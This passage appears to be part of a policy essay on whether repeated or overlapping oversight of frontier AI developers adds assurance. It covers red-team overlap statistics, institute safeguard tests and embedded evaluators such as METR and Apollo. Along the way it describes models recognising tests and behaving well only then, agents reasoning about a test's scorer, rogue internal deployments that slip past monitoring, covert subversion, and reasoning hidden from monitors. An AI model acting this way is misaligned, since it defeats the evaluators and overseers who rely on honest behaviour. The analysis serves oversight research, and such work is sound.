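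The way people combine the verdicts matters too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Because a majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, evaluators who use several AI graders would do better to have a person look into the disagreements than to count votes. This doesn't help when all the graders agree on a wrong answer.

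These experiments used questions with a fixed set of answers. Reading a million-word transcript for signs of misconduct is a different task, and the correlations there could be lower. But until somebody measures them, it would be unwise to treat agreement between AI graders as strong evidence.

### When a second checker makes the first one careless

The model so far rests on the assumption that each checker works as hard alongside others as alone. Scott Sagan questioned this assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written after the attacks of September 11, when experts were urging the United States to put more guards at nuclear sites. He described three ways additional guards could backfire. One is common-mode error, where an added guard creates a weakness that defeats the whole system, for example by secretly working for the attackers. Another is social shirking, where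 each guard relies on the others. The third is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected, as a developer would if it trained a more dangerous model because five outsiders were watching.

In Sagan's numerical example of shirking, a lone guard stops 75% of attacks, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise act independently, two stop 84% of attacks, three stop slightly fewer, and six stop none because each guard's effectiveness has fallen to zero.

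The result depends heavily on how each added guard is assumed to affect the others. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replaced the subtraction with a multiplication, so that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force then performs best with five guards, stopping about 92% of attacks, and declines slowly as more are added. With a reduction of 5%, it gets close to 100%. Bunn noted that no public data showed which version was right, and that guards could even try harder in larger groups, since those who expect to lose a fight may run away. Similarly, an evaluator might be more willing to publish a harsh finding if a second evaluator could confirm it.

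Formal models can clarify the mechanism but can't establish how strong it is. Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models government agencies that share a task and choose how much effort to put in, so each can leave the work to the others. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a generic security system and finds support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms.

Auditors would have to shirk a great deal to make a second audit useless. In the example with independent misses, a careful auditor misses 30% of faults, and two auditors together would do no better than that only if each missed about 55%. But a smaller drop in effort could still make the second audit worth less than it costs.

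### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals offer the best evidence on whether a second check adds assurance, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before one gives it to the patient. The check is independent if each nurse works out the drug and dose separately, and primed if one nurse first tells the other the expected answer.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did some form of check almost every time, but only 1.0% of these checks were independent and 92.5% were primed. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Each check took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

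When nurses chose to do a second check that the rules didn't require, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Perhaps nurses pay more attention when they are unsure. Or the nurses who ask for a second check may be more careful anyway, which an observational study can't rule out.

A randomised simulation with 82 nurses comes closer to testing Sagan's claim. Nurses who checked alone found 66% of the planted errors, and pairs who checked independently found 78%. If the nurses in each pair had missed errors independently and worked as hard as they did alone, they would have found about 89%, so the second nurse added roughly half the expected gain. Some of the shortfall was probably due to errors that are hard for anyone to spot. Reduced effort also appears to have contributed, since early-career nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair. Experienced nurses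 gained from the second check, but early-career nurses showed no clear benefit.

Other simulations have given mixed results. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that two nurses caught more errors than one but still missed many. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could have caught 29 errors at the double-check but caught none. In 14 of these cases, they checked the incorrect step and passed it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check.

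Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed why nurses skip or rush double-checks. The main reasons were interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague. The researchers also mention junior nurses who hesitate to question a senior colleague, and warn that a signature for a second check doesn't prove that anyone checked independently.

Researchers disagree about what hospitals should do. A systematic review of 13 studies, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that the research is mostly of poor quality, and that hospitals should keep independent checks but use them judiciously.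 Despite this disagreement, neither supports making two people sign for every dose. The later simulation suggests that truly independent checks do find more errors.

The size of these effects may not carry over to auditors, who spend months on a review, while nurses spend minutes on a dose. But an auditor can easily be primed. One who reads last year's clean report before opening this year's copying logs expects another clean result and may look less hard for problems.

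### The case for repeating a check

The political scientist Martin Landau wrote the classic defence of overlap in 1969. He began with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder, because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. In a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argued that if an organisation had only the "absolutely minimal number of parts," "error could not be detected."

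His argument is strong when nobody knows in advance which checks will fail, as with frontier AI. An official who removed every apparent duplicate might remove the one auditor who would have noticed a mistake. The airliner example, however, mainly supports complementary checks. The pilot landed using different equipment, and a second rudder with the same defect would not have helped.

Repeating a check exactly is most useful for exposing errors in the original. An auditor can misread a log or misconfigure a test, and a second auditor who repeats the work can discover the mistake. Repetition also helps catch false alarms. The team that accused three honest models of sandbagging might have withdrawn some of the accusations if a second team had failed to reproduce them.

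Repeating a check can also expose an auditor who gives a favourable opinion to keep a client. Suppose an auditor examined 200 copies of the weights, found 14 without the required approvals, and reported none. A second auditor who rechecked a random 20 of the 200 would have about a 78% chance of finding at least one of the 14, for perhaps a tenth of the work. An auditor who expected this recheck would have a good reason to report honestly. But the second check works only if someone other than the developer picks the second auditor. A developer that can buy one favourable opinion can probably buy another, which would make an unreliable verdict look better supported.

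### How to recognise a duplicate

Before paying for another check, a developer or regulator can try to name a specific fault that the earlier checks would probably miss and the new one would probably find. If they cannot, the new check probably duplicates the earlier ones, even if a different organisation carries it out.

Suppose a developer claims that nobody can copy its model weights without permission. A compliance auditor has matched 200 entries in the copying logs to their approvals and found nothing wrong. Someone then proposes one of the following second checks.

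| Second check | What it could find that the first would miss | Duplicate or complementary? |
|---|---|---|
| Another auditor rechecks the same 200 entries | A mistake or a false statement by the first auditor | Duplicate, useful mainly as a check on the auditor |
| Another auditor samples 200 different entries | A rare missing approval | Mostly duplicate |
| An assessor asks whether two approvals are enough | A spy with control of two engineers' laptops could approve a copy | Complementary: a different question |
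| An auditor compares the access list with customer contracts and datacentre bills | The copy in a customer's datacentre | Complementary: new evidence |
| A red team goes after any copy it can find | A way in that no document mentions | Complementary: a different method |
| A red team attacks only the sites on the access list | A technical weakness at those sites | Complementary, but still misses the customer's copy |

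The second sample is a borderline case. It somewhat raises the chance of finding a rare missing approval, which may be worth a few days' work.

A check that passes this test may still cost too much, but those that look for shared failures are sometimes cheap. An auditor could probably compare the access list with a year of contracts and bills in a few weeks, for well under $100,000. Suppose missing entries of this kind explained all of the 15% of faults that escape every ordinary audit in the earlier example, and the comparison found half of those faults. The comparison would then be worth about $3.8 million, more than three times as much as a third audit of the logs.

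## What do additional red teams find?

A red team complements an audit of company records because it uses a different method. A second red team uses much the same method as the first, so the reason to hire it is to find weaknesses that the first team missed. Government institutes have tested the same company's safeguards and run joint exercises, but hardly anyone has published how many weaknesses were found by more than one team.

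### What a success and a failure prove

A red team that steals a copy of a developer's model weights has proved that theft is possible, at least for the version of the system it attacked and with the access it had. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because an unskilled team would fail even against a weak system.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a failure should reassure an outsider. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the team breaks a dangerously weak system, and *q*₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one, which may still have minor flaws. A failed attempt multiplies the odds that the system is dangerously weak by

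(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that a system is dangerously weak. If a red team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break this system cuts the odds ninefold, and the 5% falls to about 0.6%. If the team instead breaks 85% of acceptable systems, the 5% falls only to 3.4%. The team's success rate against weak systems is therefore not enough to determine how much its failure should reassure the outsider.

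These rates are illustrative, and developers rarely know the real ones. To estimate *q*₁, a developer can have the team attack a system with a known weakness. According to Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, AI companies often build such systems but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

Attempts are also easy to overcount. An expert who tries 100 attacks, adapting each one to the result of the last, has made one attempt in Kaur's sense. A second attempt would need a fresh start, for instance by another person without the first expert's notes.

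With a fixed list of prompts, each prompt is closer to a separate attempt. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, a test of 520 prompts has a 0.5% chance of finding nothing. If it does so for one in 10,000, the chance is 95%. A clean result on such a test is therefore good evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones.

### Tests by the American and British institutes

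The details below come from two September 2025 accounts of tests by CAISI and the UK's AISI: OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

| | Security of ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | Anthropic's filters against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | CAISI | AISI | CAISI and AISI |
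| Time | July 2025, with further probing of the released product | May to August 2025, with roughly weekly meetings | Repeated tests before and after release, with daily contact at critical times |
| Access | Early access to the product | Prototypes, models without some safeguards, internal policies, reasoning of the monitoring models | Prototypes, models with and without safeguards, design documents, live filter scores |
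| Published findings | Two vulnerabilities | More than a dozen reports | Several kinds of weakness, no total |
| Overlap between teams | None to measure, as only one institute took part | None to measure, as only one institute took part | Not published |
| Repairs | Within one business day | Changes to the product, enforcement and training | Some patches and one redesign |

The two institutes that worked with OpenAI examined different things, so their findings could all be new without showing how often two teams find the same problems. CAISI's work does show the value of mixed skills. Its testers first thought the two vulnerabilities they had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker. They then combined these with a weakness specific to AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. A team that knew only conventional computer security might have stopped after judging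 the two vulnerabilities useless.

It is harder to say how much AISI added. Other testers spent more than 5,000 hours on OpenAI's biological safeguards across three campaigns, but OpenAI hasn't published what they found or when, so some of AISI's reports may have repeated their findings. OpenAI had also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts during AISI's testing. This made testing faster, but some of the weaknesses would be much harder for a criminal to find with that system on.

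Anthropic's case comes closest to two teams testing the same safeguards. However, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says CAISI did its work with both companies in partnership with AISI, so it would be a mistake to count the two institutes as independent. Both companies also wrote their own accounts and had an incentive to choose examples that ended in a fix.

Anthropic also runs public bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. It says from experience that bounties bring in many varied reports, while expert teams find subtler problems that take deep technical knowledge to spot. This is plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures that would let a regulator compare what a bounty finds with what another expert team would find.

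### Joint exercises

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has members in nine countries and the European Union, according to UK AISI (2026). Many institutes take part in its joint exercises, but they mostly divide the work instead of repeating it.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore's institute ran more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages through two open-weight models. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya's institute worked on these results but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the tests. A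 report that names nine participants can therefore be based on only one set of tests.

The third exercise tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two parts. Singapore led the first, which tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Other institutes translated the tasks and reviewed the results, and France and South Korea also ran variations. In the second, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on cybersecurity challenges. The main aim was to improve testing methods, not to find faults for developers to repair.

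The reviewers in the fraud and leaks tests disagreed with two AI judges on about 23% and 28% of results. In most languages the AI judges were more lenient, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. People with different skills, including native speakers, noticed things that another automated judge might well have missed.

In the cybersecurity tests, the two models ran into bugs in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have made the models look less capable than they were. Adding institutes that used the same environment would not have solved this problem unless somebody examined the transcripts.

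The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has since published a shared guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A shared method makes results easier to compare, but it also makes the institutes more likely to miss the same faults.

### Estimating what remains unfound

If two teams test the same system independently, the overlap between their findings can indicate how many weaknesses remain. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

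Suppose the first team finds 20 weaknesses and the second finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first team's list. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's weaknesses. If those 15 are a fair sample of all the weaknesses, the first team also found about two-thirds of the total, so the total is about 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, which leaves about five undiscovered. The second team found half of the estimated total, so a third team of the same quality would probably find two or three of those.

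The estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. If the teams had found eight weaknesses in common, the estimate would be about ten unfound weaknesses, and with 12 in common it would be two.

The estimate is usually too low, because teams tend to find the same easy weaknesses. If a system has 20 easy weaknesses and 30 hard ones, and two teams each find 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, each team finds 19 in total. On average, about 13 of these will be the same, so the formula gives a total of about 28. The teams have found 25 between them, so they would conclude that only about three remain, when the real number is 25. Weaknesses that neither team could find, such as a copy of the weights at a site nobody told them about, don't affect the estimate.

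The estimate can also be too high. Anthropic gave the institutes a list of known vulnerabilities, which saves testers time but reduces the overlap. Fixing vulnerabilities between the two tests also reduces it. If one team attacks the product's security while the other tests its biological safeguards, they may share no findings, and then the formula divides by zero.

A fair estimate therefore needs two teams that get similar instructions, test the same version of the system and don't know each other's results. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access to a model after updates replace it, so that others can repeat an evaluation. The developer could still repair the public product while the teams work on the older version.

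Somebody also has to decide when two findings are the same. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no agreement on scope or assessment criteria, so two teams may divide up the same problem differently. One sensible rule is to count two findings as one if a single repair would fix both.

With more than two teams, a lower bound devised by the statistician Anne Chao is more useful. If *f*₁ weaknesses appear on only one team's list and *f*₂ appear on exactly two, there are probably at least about *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) more that every team missed. Suppose ten teams find 40 weaknesses, including 12 that only one team found and eight that exactly two teams found. The bound is then 12² / (2 × 8), or about nine more weaknesses.

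Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for AI red teams, although researchers have applied related statistics to AI. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which cites Chao's bound, estimates how much of a machine-learning system's real use falls in situations with too little data. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses when a developer can stop testing.

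The new method builds on an older estimate by I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If 30 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session produces a new kind is about 3%. The new method lets a developer check a cautious upper limit on this chance after every session and stop as soon as the limit is low enough. It works like a bet that the chance is below the developer's threshold. The stake starts at 1, grows a little after each session without a new kind of failure, and shrinks after each session with one. When the stake reaches 20, the developer can stop with 95% confidence that the chance is below the threshold. Early sessions find many new kinds of failure, which could prolong the test, so the method combines bets that start at different times.

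Li and colleagues tried the method on records of coding agents with 538 kinds of failure. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. That limit is loose, because at most about a fifth of the recorded sessions contained a failure. The method also measures the risk in ordinary use, so it is little help in estimating the risk from an attacker who searches for one rare weakness and then exploits it repeatedly.

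### When more attempts stop helping

The third joint exercise offers some evidence on diminishing returns, though the attempts were made by AI agents solving security challenges, not by human red teams. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports ten attempts at each task. On one set of 79 tasks, one model solved 39 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so on 45. A single failure would therefore have been misleading for about half the tasks. But the uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so most of the benefit of repeated attempts came early.

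Larger budgets helped even less. Doubling one model's budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or word fragments) hardly raised its success rate on a harder set of tasks, even though it had used up its whole budget in about 81% of its failures. UK AISI cautions that more capable models might make better use of the extra budget.

A human team can get stuck in a similar way if its members keep trying variations of an approach that doesn't work, and another month won't help them much. But people can also learn about a system over time, as CAISI's testers did when they returned to two apparently harmless flaws. Anthropic likewise reports that teams found more complex weaknesses as they came to know its systems. Time alone may not explain the improvement, since the company was also giving them better access and new versions to attack.

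### Retesting after a repair

A retest brings new evidence because the system has changed, so it isn't a duplicate check even though the same team asks the same question in the same way. It also takes less work than a first test, because the team already has access and knows how the attack works.

Repeating the original attack shows only whether the repair stops that attack. The team also needs to try close variations and look for weaknesses that the repair introduced. After the institutes found one particularly serious weakness, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks. Such a redesign needs a broader retest than a small patch.

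Over several rounds, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI strengthened them. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to defeat the full set of safeguards, and developing an attack set off many warnings, which would probably have got a real attacker banned. The growing effort needed for each success is better evidence of improvement than a list of completed repairs, but this evidence applies only to the safeguards as they were in August 2025. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

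### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were already reasoning about how their test's scorer worked. Test recognition is a serious problem for repeated testing because it can make every team miss the same fault.

An outsider might start with a 5% estimate that a model is dangerous. If a dangerous model had a 50% chance of recognising all the planned tests and behaving well throughout, clean results from even 100 excellent teams could not lower that estimate below about 2.6%. Kaur makes a similar argument, and adds that developers can be misled about how good their testers are. A team might easily expose a dangerous ability in a practice model that doesn't recognise tests, and then fail to expose one in the real model because it does.

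More realistic tests should help, which is partly why UK AISI recommends realistic tasks and tools. A developer can also test a new model on past requests from real users. But ordinary requests rarely give a model a chance to do something catastrophic, and a test that does may look suspicious.

How much it matters that a model recognises a test depends on what the red team is testing. Recognition could ruin a test of whether the model secretly works against its developers. It matters less when the team attacks a separate filter, and hardly at all when the team tries to steal the weights from a storage server. There, the people guarding the server are more likely to change their behaviour. Engineers who know a red team is coming may check approvals more carefully that week, so only a few executives should know the date.

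### More teams, more varied teams or more access

None of these cases compares the options at equal cost, so any ranking is tentative. The evidence is strongest for making teams more varied. CAISI's attack depended on two kinds of expertise, and the reviewers in the joint exercise caught failures that AI judges had missed. A developer whose first red team consisted of computer security specialists would probably gain more from adding a few biologists or native speakers of Kiswahili than from adding more security specialists.

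It also often makes sense to spend money on improving one team's access before hiring a second team with poor access. Both companies found that giving testers prototypes, design details and versions without safeguards made weaknesses easier to find. Extra weeks are worth paying for while a team is still learning or has a repaired system to test, but much less so once it is repeating itself.

A second team with the same skills and access is the weakest option, and it can take up a lot of the developer's time. OpenAI built special configurations for AISI, and it would have to repeat much of that work for a team that needed different ones. Adding a similar team can still be worthwhile if a missed fault would be catastrophic, or if the developer wants to know how many weaknesses remain.

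A developer that hires two teams could get some of both benefits by having them spend most of their time on different parts of the system and perhaps a fifth on the same part, without sharing results. Comparing their findings on the shared part would give a rough estimate of what both teams had missed there, though not in the rest of the system.

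## Do evaluators inside the company give more assurance for the burden?

Red teams usually visit for a few weeks, so the company has to explain its systems again to the next team. An evaluator who stays, or returns regularly, needs most of that explanation only once. In 2026 developers tried three arrangements with this advantage. METR assessed four companies over the same month, Anthropic gave six METR researchers nearly the same access as its own employees, and OpenAI divided a set of questions among four organisations.

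### One assessor for four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. It assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR added its own tests and public evidence, and sorted everything into means (what harm agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked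 the means to make it withstand strong security and monitoring. METR expected them to become substantially better at this within months.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided what non-public information of its own METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies saw a week before publication but could not veto.

The companies save work because METR assesses them over a period instead of assessing each model. Separate assessments of each release would repeat many questions about the company, such as how it monitors its agents. If preparing for one check costs $2 million, the invented figure used earlier, a company that releases six models a year would spend $12 million preparing for six full assessments but $4 million preparing for two periodic ones. The real saving would be smaller because somebody still has to test each new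 model. Periodic assessments also don't delay releases.

Companies can reuse the evidence too. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI updated answers it had already given for the Frontier Risk Report. METR had also received some of the private evidence behind its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) through other work with Anthropic.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments are much more promising for risks from misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release. This seems right, since a misaligned model can do damage inside a company before any customer uses it. But long gaps between assessments are a problem: METR tentatively planned the next round for late 2026, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, four months after the first round's window closed. A company could avoid long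 gaps by inviting the assessor back whenever it starts using a much more capable model internally.

With a single assessor there is no duplication between assessors, but anything METR tends to overlook, it could overlook at all four companies.

Outsiders learned more than usual from this report, though it had limits, which METR describes candidly. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth took part and withdrew. If one of the four left the next round, that would be harder to hide, because readers now know that these four took part in the first.

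The companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR noted this only when it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, so the report gives little help to a customer who wants to know which of them monitors its agents best.

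### Anthropic's three tiers

METR could improve Anthropic's safety arguments from outside the company. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read Anthropic's draft case that its models posed little risk of sabotage, asked the company to complete a checklist of important assumptions, and followed up in writing and in calls with staff. An early version of the review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. The final version listed nine minor and three significant issues, and METR says that Anthropic had addressed many of the earlier ones. The review was useful and the burden modest, but METR depended on the documents and answers that Anthropic chose to supply.

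Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a three-tier access system that Anthropic announced in October 2026. At the first tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. At the third, they have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

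METR is the only evaluator at the third tier. Its six researchers can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' internal design. Anthropic cannot veto what the researchers publish about its risks, incidents and practices. If it redacts something, they can say whether they agree with the redaction, without revealing what was removed.

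SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended.

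METR and SecureBio complement each other well. METR has reviewed the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research, while SecureBio covers the weapons chapter. Anthropic can prepare one document for both, and if it leaves something out, METR's researchers might find it elsewhere in the company. Faculty's work could overlap with METR's, since both may test for misaligned behaviour.

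Anthropic no longer has to negotiate over each document METR wants to see. But its staff have to spend time talking with the researchers, and six more people are close to its secrets for as long as they stay. Nobody has published figures for either burden.

The third tier can give outsiders the most assurance. At the first tier, they can't tell whether a favourable review is typical or whether Anthropic blocked a less favourable one.

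### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length. The agreements mainly cover how models behave during training and inside the company, and the safeguards around them. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's system rewards success.

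| Assessor | Main question | Team and time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards detect it? | Six people for four months | Two reports, with possible redactions of confidential information |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including in ways its own tests and monitors missed? | Not stated in OpenAI's description | Not stated in OpenAI's description |
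| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good enough, and do they cover enough? | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training, and how can OpenAI fix the problems? | Researchers working at OpenAI, with no length stated | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

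OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have yet to settle its scope.

Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and can report if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo.

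The four remits mostly complement one another. Transluce's work affects how much anyone should rely on OpenAI's test results, because a clean result on a weak test means little. Apollo's and METR's work may overlap more, because both will examine training records for signs that a model learned to misbehave. If OpenAI gives them the same run and they work separately, the overlap between their findings would roughly indicate how many problems both missed.

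Narrow remits spare OpenAI the work and risk of opening most of the company to outsiders. It can prepare particular models and datasets and choose which staff will answer questions. But it has to negotiate four sets of terms and prepare four packages of evidence, some of which probably overlap. Under Anthropic's arrangement, one team can move between several of the areas these remits cover without negotiating new terms.

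thezvi points out that none of the four remits covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which a compliance auditor would have to check. thezvi also compares Goodfire's role to contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should expect less assurance from a team whose main job is to help the developer fix problems.

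### The dispute over publication and trade secrets

In September Amodei proposed that outside evaluators publish their key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

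The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets in their reports or take them to competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

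OpenAI had not followed that practice in its own summer pilot. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to attack the system that monitors its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Apollo's terms are better than those of the pilot and of the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR could not publish without approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff.

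Trade secrets are hard to separate from evidence about risk. Companies now monitor agents partly by reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. If a developer adopted an architecture in which models did more of their reasoning internally and wrote less of it down, the monitors would have less to read. An evaluator would need to know about that change, but competitors would also like to know how the design works. METR can examine almost everything at Anthropic except architecture, so it might see that monitoring had got worse without learning why.

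A company can protect real secrets without making its evaluators untrustworthy. In its 2025 review, METR considered what kind of information Anthropic's redactions covered, whether the public explanation for them was sound, whether they balanced commercial interests fairly against the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions reasonable. Anthropic had also marked each one in the text. Unlike readers of the summer pilot's summary, readers of such a report know where something is missing and have an outsider's opinion of whether it matters.

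According to Reuters, the parties also discussed having company employees watch embedded teams as they work. In the summer pilot, both researchers had escorts at OpenAI's offices and used company devices that never left the premises. Escorts make theft harder, but they take up staff time. An engineer is also less likely to mention an embarrassing problem when an escort is in the room.

### Barring evaluators from working for competitors

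Another proposal was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at a competitor at the same time, since someone who sees both companies' training methods could pass on an idea without meaning to. A bar would reduce that risk, but an evaluator could still move to the competitor after the first job ends and would remember much of what they saw.

The cost depends on whether the bar applies to people or to whole organisations. If it applies only to people, METR needs a separate team for each company, but the teams can share questions and test methods. If it applies to organisations, each company needs a different evaluator with its own methods. Suppose a good assessment costs $2 million to design and $1 million to carry out at each company. One organisation could assess four companies for $6 million, while four organisations that each designed their own would need $12 million. The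 developers might hardly notice the difference, because each would still host one evaluator. The evaluators and their donors would pay most of the extra cost, and would have to find four times as many people able to design an assessment.

An organisation-wide bar would also have made the Frontier Risk Report impossible in its present form. Suppose one evaluator reports that Anthropic's monitors miss 30% of planted attacks, and another reports that OpenAI's miss 15%. OpenAI's monitors may be better, or its evaluator may have planted easier attacks. A single evaluator using the same attacks at both companies could tell which explanation is right. METR avoided inviting such comparisons in public, so outsiders currently get only part of the benefit. But METR can still use one company's answers to judge whether another's are plausible.

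The strongest argument for different evaluators is that they may have different blind spots. Gaining that benefit doesn't require barring evaluators from working with both companies, since two organisations could each examine both and compare methods. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that no organisation-wide bar applies to it.

### Small teams that depend on the company

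The security specialist Jacob Krell doubts that six people can keep up with Anthropic's internal documents. Anthropic compares the evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out in comments published by Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the arrangement as the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Krell also prefers it to having no evaluators inside, so the two don't really disagree.

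Krell's objection applies more to METR's broad remit at Anthropic than to Apollo's at OpenAI, where a team of the same size has four claims to test. A narrow remit makes a small team's work manageable but leaves more of the company unexamined. Both teams' reports should state what they did not examine, as Apollo has promised to do.

The companies also choose their evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team and picks the staff they can speak to. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's announcement confirms the point about staff. Thezvi criticises the terms but calls the four organisations good choices. OpenAI's ability to decline to renew a strict evaluator is therefore a more immediate problem than the quality of the evaluators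 it picked.

Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence PBC, told Reuters that evaluators' privileged access "comes at a cost". A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that OpenAI could withdraw METR's access and free computing if it disliked what METR wrote. METR acknowledges some influence of this kind. It left some unflattering claims out of the Frontier Risk Report that were neither firmly defensible nor especially relevant, and it objected only to significant redactions.

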